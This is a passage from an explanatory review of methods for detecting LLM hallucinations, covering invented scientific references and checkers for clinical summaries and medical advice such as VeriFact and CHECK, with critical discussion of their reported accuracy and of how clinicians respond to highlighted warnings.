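Scientific references are easier to check in bulk because large public indexes list most published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They tested only whether a work with the cited title exists, in four steps:

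1. A program extracts each title and looks for a close match in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removes items that are probably not academic works, such as news stories, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The program extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeats the search. That reduced the share to 1.54%.
4. It searches Google Scholar for whatever is left.

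Some real references still fail all four steps because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes. To avoid counting these as invented, the researchers measured the unmatched rate before language models came into wide use and subtracted it from later rates. This makes a large difference, because the remaining excess in most collections was well below the 1.54% left after the third step.

The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025 the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical articles) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). The researchers estimate a total of 146,932 invented references in these four collections for 2025. The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed about as common as before. Fields whose abstracts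 showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports a link with AI.

Subtracting a baseline gives a rate for a whole collection, but it doesn't identify which unmatched references are invented. Someone still has to look each one up, and journals evidently seldom do. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published, 85.3% of the suspect references remained in the published versions.

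The count also leaves out citations of real papers for claims they do not make, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common and harder to detect. In law, too, checking that a cited source exists does not show whether it supports the claim.

Consultancy reports have no comparable index or count, so the evidence consists of individual cases. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) reported one in June.

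Even the existence check may become less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for publications that don't exist. Their program accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so an invented reference that enough authors copy would pass as real.

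## Clinical summaries and advice: the patient's record and medical knowledge

Much of the evidence needed to check claims about a patient is in a private record rather than a public database. A summary of a hospital stay should be faithful to that record, while advice about treatment should agree with medical knowledge and suit the patient. Researchers have mostly built separate detectors for these tasks. VeriFact compares summaries with the patient's record, and CHECK compares answers with a database of clinical trials.

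### VeriFact: comparing a summary with the record

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. Each one can take 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026), so hospitals are interested in having a language model write the draft. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that checks the part of the summary that recounts the hospital stay. It works in four steps:

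1. It splits the text into statements, which are either whole sentences or claims with one fact each.
2. It splits the patient's other notes in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database.
3. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant entries from the database.
4. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, compares the statement with these entries and gives a verdict and a reason.

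Each statement gets one of three verdicts. "Supported" means the record fully supports the statement. "Not Supported" covers statements the record contradicts or supports only in part. "Not Addressed" means the record doesn't mention the matter.

In one example, a model's summary stated that a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection needed a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. According to the nursing notes, he had the tube for a procedure and staff removed it soon afterwards, so VeriFact marked the statement "Not Supported". It marked the summary's mention of vomiting "Not Addressed" because the retrieved entries did not mention any. A doctor could correct the reason for the tube from the notes, but would have to find out whether the model had invented the vomiting or nobody had written it down.

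Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. For each patient they had two accounts of the stay, one written by the treating doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B from the notes. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and the majority label became the reference. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final version of the collection, which has 13,070 statements, as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*.

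| Statements | Agreement between clinicians | The same, where at least one chose "Not Supported" | VeriFact's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's account, claims | 88.5% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| Model's account, sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% | 92.7% |
| Doctor's account, claims | 73.3% | 33.2% | 79.2% (two labels) |
| Doctor's account, sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% | 78.5% (two labels) |

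The "two labels" figures merge "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed", which makes the task easier. VeriFact often confused the two, and merging them raised its agreement on the doctors' accounts by 10 to 15 points.

### Did VeriFact outperform clinicians?

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the figures they rely on are not directly comparable. VeriFact's best agreement, 92.7%, is for sentences, while the clinicians' best, 88.5%, is for claims. The study also compared VeriFact's verdicts with a majority label, which evens out individual mistakes, but compared each clinician with other individuals.

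As a rough calculation, suppose two clinicians each choose correctly between two labels 94% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will agree on about 89% of statements (0.94² + 0.06²). Agreement of 88.5% between clinicians is therefore compatible with each of them being right about 94% of the time, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8% on the same claims. For sentences, the same calculation gives each clinician an accuracy of about 92%, level with VeriFact. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that VeriFact's best figure rose to 93.2% in the published version of the study, and again compares it with 88.5% for clinicians.

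The clinicians agreed far less about errors than about sound statements. Three clinicians form three pairs, so a two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement. The figures of 31% to 34% suggest that clinicians were split on nearly every statement that any of them marked "Not Supported". This is partly because one careless label was enough to put a sound statement in this group. Still, the reference labels are least certain for the statements that a detector most needs to catch. Most statements in the model's accounts were supported, so high overall agreement is weak evidence that VeriFact catches errors.

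Agreement was lower on the doctors' accounts partly because the doctors knew more than the available notes contained. The collection consists mainly of intensive-care notes and reports on scans and heart tests, while the doctors had also talked to patients and read notes from other wards. Many of their statements were probably true but not supported by the notes, like the background details in the BBC journalists' summaries. Similarly, if a doctor edited a model's draft to add something the patient had said, VeriFact might flag the addition even though it improved the summary.

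Splitting the text caused errors too. One model-written sentence listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and several conditions they had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. VeriFact extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which makes no medical sense. Splitting also depends on the model used. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts from clinical notes, while Llama 3 extracted fewer facts and did so inconsistently.

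### One verdict on a whole summary

Asking a judge model for a single verdict on each summary could save a hospital computation, but this approach had poor results in a radiology study. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, used Russian-language records of 30 patients who had had abdominal CT scans. Six models summarised each record for a radiologist. Groups of three radiologists agreed on scores for the 180 summaries, including a yes-or-no score for hallucination, which here mainly means information that is not in the record. Six open models with 21 to 33 billion parameters judged the same summaries.

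On hallucinations, the judges' consistency with the radiologists was between 0.37 and 0.55. The statistic is Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to mistake for a correlation or a percentage. With two raters, it has a simple relation to Spearman's correlation ρ:

ρ = 2W − 1

A W of 0.5 therefore means no correlation. If each figure compares one judge with the radiologists' agreed score, the correlations were between −0.26 and 0.10, close to what guessing would produce. The conversion assumes that W was corrected for tied scores, which are unavoidable on a yes-or-no scale. Without that correction, W would understate the agreement.

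The radiologists' average scores raise another doubt. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the summary contains a hallucination. Yet Llama 3.3 70B, which scored best for relevance and structure, averaged 0.90 for hallucination, while the model that scored worst on both averaged 0.60. The higher-rated summaries may have contained more unsupported details, or the scale may have been reversed.

The LLM judges accepted some false statements and rejected some correct ones. One judge passed a summary that added alcohol abuse to the history of a patient whose record mentioned only smoking. In another case, a judge rejected a chest X-ray dated 4 April 2025 as invented, although it was in the record. A judge also flagged "non-small-cell lung cancer" where the record had "squamous cell carcinoma", which is a type of non-small-cell lung cancer. Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges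 to look for hallucinations in medical texts.

Other researchers report better agreement on different tasks. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test by Croxford and colleagues in which o3-mini scored summaries of patient records on nine aspects of quality. Its intraclass correlation coefficient with clinicians was 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. But only some of the nine aspects concern accuracy, so a model can agree well with clinicians on overall quality and still miss factual errors.

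Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, combined the verdicts of five models on facts from summaries of cancer research. Agreement with a panel of experts was highest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, when four of the five models had to accept a fact. Agreement among the experts was 0.43, but the two figures are not directly comparable because combining verdicts removes some individual mistakes, as with VeriFact. The task was in some ways easier than Borisov and colleagues'. The models checked single facts against short abstracts instead of judging whole summaries of records of 2,000 to 4,600 words, and some of the facts contained planted errors.

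### CHECK: a medical database and a second opinion

Checking medical advice requires evidence from outside the patient's record, because the record does not show whether a treatment works. In *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) introduce CHECK, which combines a lookup in a medical database with a classifier that needs no database.

For the lookup, an LLM judge decides separately whether the database supports an answer and whether it contradicts it.

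| Supported? | Contradicted? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fact |
| No | Yes | Hallucination |
| Yes | Yes | Judgment error |
| No | No | Coverage gap |

Keeping coverage gaps separate avoids treating whatever the database lacks as false.

The classifier uses the probabilities that several language models assign to each possible next word. It checks whether these are spread over many words, or change when the question is reworded or a different model is used. This extends the idea behind semantic entropy from one model to several. The classifier still cannot catch falsehoods that all the models learned in training, which the database is meant to catch.

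CHECK then compares the two results:

- **Both find a fact:** the answer passes.
- **Both find a hallucination:** CHECK flags the answer.
- **Only the database finds a hallucination:** a person reviews the answer, because the models may have learned something false.
- **Only the classifier finds one:** a person reviews the answer for a possible error in reasoning.
- **The database has a coverage gap:** the classifier gives a provisional verdict and a person confirms it.

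Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues tested the lookup by asking Llama 3.3 70B to answer 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. They varied the text the model could access before answering.

| What the model read | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's title | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| The full trial record in its original data format | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
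| A curated summary of the trial | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

Hallucinations fell from 31% to 0.3% because the model was given a curated summary instead of a title. The paper's abstract credits CHECK with this reduction, but it didn't come from detecting and removing errors. The judge and the answering model were both Llama 3.3 70B, so they could make the same mistakes. The curated summaries also seem to come from the database that the judge consulted. If so, the 97% mostly measures faithfulness to that material.

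The classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 on the trial questions and up to 0.96 on other medical collections. Its accuracy on the trial questions was 91%, compared with about 80% for calling every answer factual. Most of its examples of facts came from answers written with a curated summary, while its examples of hallucinations came largely from answers written with only a title, so it may have learned partly to recognise whether the model had been given enough information. Its good results on other collections suggest that it learned more than this, but one of those collections used deliberately written errors.

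Using CHECK's scores to decide which of GPT-4o's answers needed more work also raised the model's result on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam by five percentage points, to 92.1%. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a more direct method, which splits an answer into facts, checks each one against newly retrieved passages and rewrites those it classifies as false, up to three times. Because the rewriting is automatic, a false alarm can turn a correct statement into a wrong one before anyone sees it.

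### Separate checkers for facts, citations and context

A medical answer can contain several kinds of error at once. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model fail. The system's hallucination detector uses seven LLM judges, each with its own task. One checks medical facts, another checks whether citations are real and relevant, and a third looks for details of the user's question that the answer ignored, distorted or invented. The other four cover logic, safety, instructions and any other errors.

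This arrangement separates factuality from faithfulness. If a user mentions a penicillin allergy and the answer recommends a related drug, the medical statements may all be correct, but the answer doesn't account for the most important detail in the question. Another model decides which checkers to run. It always runs those for medical facts and safety, but runs the context checker only when an answer seems to need it, so a neglected detail could go undetected.

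The combined verdict was correct on 81.9% of 260 cases, half of which contained errors. The system caught 83.2% of the errors, and 79.8% of its flags were correct, though that share would fall if errors were rarer. These figures measure only the final verdict, not how well the citation or context checker works alone.

The test may also have been easier than ordinary use. The faulty cases came from a collection of prompts that had made older GPT models fail, while the sound ones were near-ideal answers that physicians had vetted for HealthBench. Differences in style or subject could help a judge tell the two groups apart. Agreement with the reference labels also depended on the judge, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.638 for the GPT-based detector and 0.369 for a version based on Claude.

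### Errors that these checks miss

A faithful summary repeats any mistake in the record. VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true, although doctors copy old text into new notes and a corrected error can remain in an earlier one. VeriFact did better when it searched the patient's whole record instead of only the latest admission, but the wider search could also retrieve more outdated notes. Putting the retrieved entries in date order made no clear difference, which led Chung and colleagues to suspect that dates had little effect on the judge's verdicts. VeriFact, like MiniCheck, could therefore accept an outdated metformin dose even if a newer note corrected it.

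Sound general advice can be wrong for a particular patient. Metformin is often the first drug for type 2 diabetes, so a medical database would support recommending it, but doctors should not prescribe it to someone with severe kidney disease. Checking the advice against only the patient's record could also miss the error, because the record may contain the kidney results without mentioning metformin. A detector has to combine those results with the rule about metformin and kidney disease.

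Models often fail to combine the patient's record with medical knowledge. *Comparative Analysis of Generative AI Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* (2025) tested eight systems. Heydari and Alavi (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* that 75% of the systems overlooked contraindications, which are reasons not to give a patient a particular drug. The test had few cases, and the systems are no longer current.

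Omissions are harder to detect because a detector that checks claims has no statement to check. In VeriFact's test, the model's accounts had a median length of 164 words, and the doctors' had 334. An account that left out a dangerous allergy could still have every statement marked "Supported".

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a way to find omissions in summaries. Clinicians first list the key facts that a summary should contain, and several language models then vote on whether it includes each one. This reverses the usual comparison. In MiniCheck's notation, an ordinary check computes M(record, claim), while this one computes M(summary, key fact). The method can detect a missing allergy only if a clinician put that allergy on the list. It is suitable for testing a system on a fixed set of patients, but using it for each new patient would require someone to read the record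 and write a list, which is much of the work that the automatic summary was supposed to save.

Clinicians also disagree about what belongs on such a list. Borisov and colleagues found that radiologists who mainly see cancer patients wanted details of past treatment and tumour markers, while those who interpret routine screening scans considered these details unnecessary. The radiologists were also divided on whether to list the patient's medicines. Whether a missing detail counts as an error therefore depends partly on who will read the summary.

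### Grading errors by possible harm

A simple count of errors gives a misspelt ward name the same weight as a tenfold overdose. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a classification of errors in medical summaries with an assessment of clinical safety.

Grading by harm can also expose dangers that a count of false statements would miss. In one test, a language model drafted replies to 156 simulated messages from patients of a radiation oncology clinic. About 11 of the drafts (7.1%) posed a risk of severe harm, and one posed a risk of death. These drafts usually underestimated how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. A reply that tells a patient to mention a symptom at the next appointment could delay emergency treatment even if it contains no false statement.

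Pan and colleagues' detector counts unsafe recommendations separately from false facts. On prompts chosen to cause errors, it found unsafe recommendations in about 12% of answers by models trained to reason and 14% of answers by other models. False or outdated medical facts were more common, at 29% for proprietary models and 49% for open ones. A hospital that chose a model by its total number of errors would give the most weight to false or outdated facts, which are not necessarily more dangerous than unsafe recommendations.

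The risk of harm also depends on how clinicians use the text. Stanford University reports that a tool for drafting discharge summaries proved safe in a pilot at its hospital in 2025, and that using it was associated with lower burnout. That result applies to a particular workflow, so it does not establish that the drafts would be safe if doctors stopped reading them carefully.

### How people respond to drafts and warnings

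*Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) compared summaries by physicians with those from a language model built into a hospital's record system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the test covered 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the model's text than of the physicians', but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in it. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* reports that overall quality scores were similar because the model's summaries were at least as complete and concise as the physicians'. The lighter editing may partly reflect these strengths, but it also raises the concern that doctors overlook mistakes in polished text.

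Highlighting doubtful sentences might help. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Their 12 participants were employees of the researchers' organisation or crowdworkers, and the paper does not describe any of them as clinicians. The participants read answers about a fictional company, so they could not rely on what they already knew. Each answer came with three multiple-choice questions, a five-minute limit and a button that opened the source documents.

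The researchers planted at most one contradiction and at most one unsupported addition in each answer. GPT-5 then labelled every sentence, and the participants saw its labels in different forms. Each participant used all four displays, with 20 answers per display.

| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradictions and unsupported additions | 87.5% |
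| Separate colours and a short explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly improved accuracy, but the differences among them were too small to establish which was best. Participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, including the one with explanations, which brought no measurable gain over separate colours alone.

One possible reason is that explanations partly replaced checking. Participants opened the source documents about 12 times per 20 answers with separate colours, but 9 times when explanations were added. Some said the explanations let them answer immediately. The evidence for a difference in checking was weak, and opening a document does not prove that someone read it. The result still shows why a hospital should measure whether warnings help doctors find errors, as well as whether doctors like them.

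The warnings in this experiment were also unusually reliable. GPT-5 flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, performing much better than Pan and colleagues' detector did on medical answers. In a further round, Kamei and colleagues reversed labels for half of the answers. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right with reversed labels and 90.0% with unaltered ones. Because the two sets used different questions, the labels may not account for the whole difference. The participants had also been told that highlighting could be wrong, and they could open the source documents throughout.
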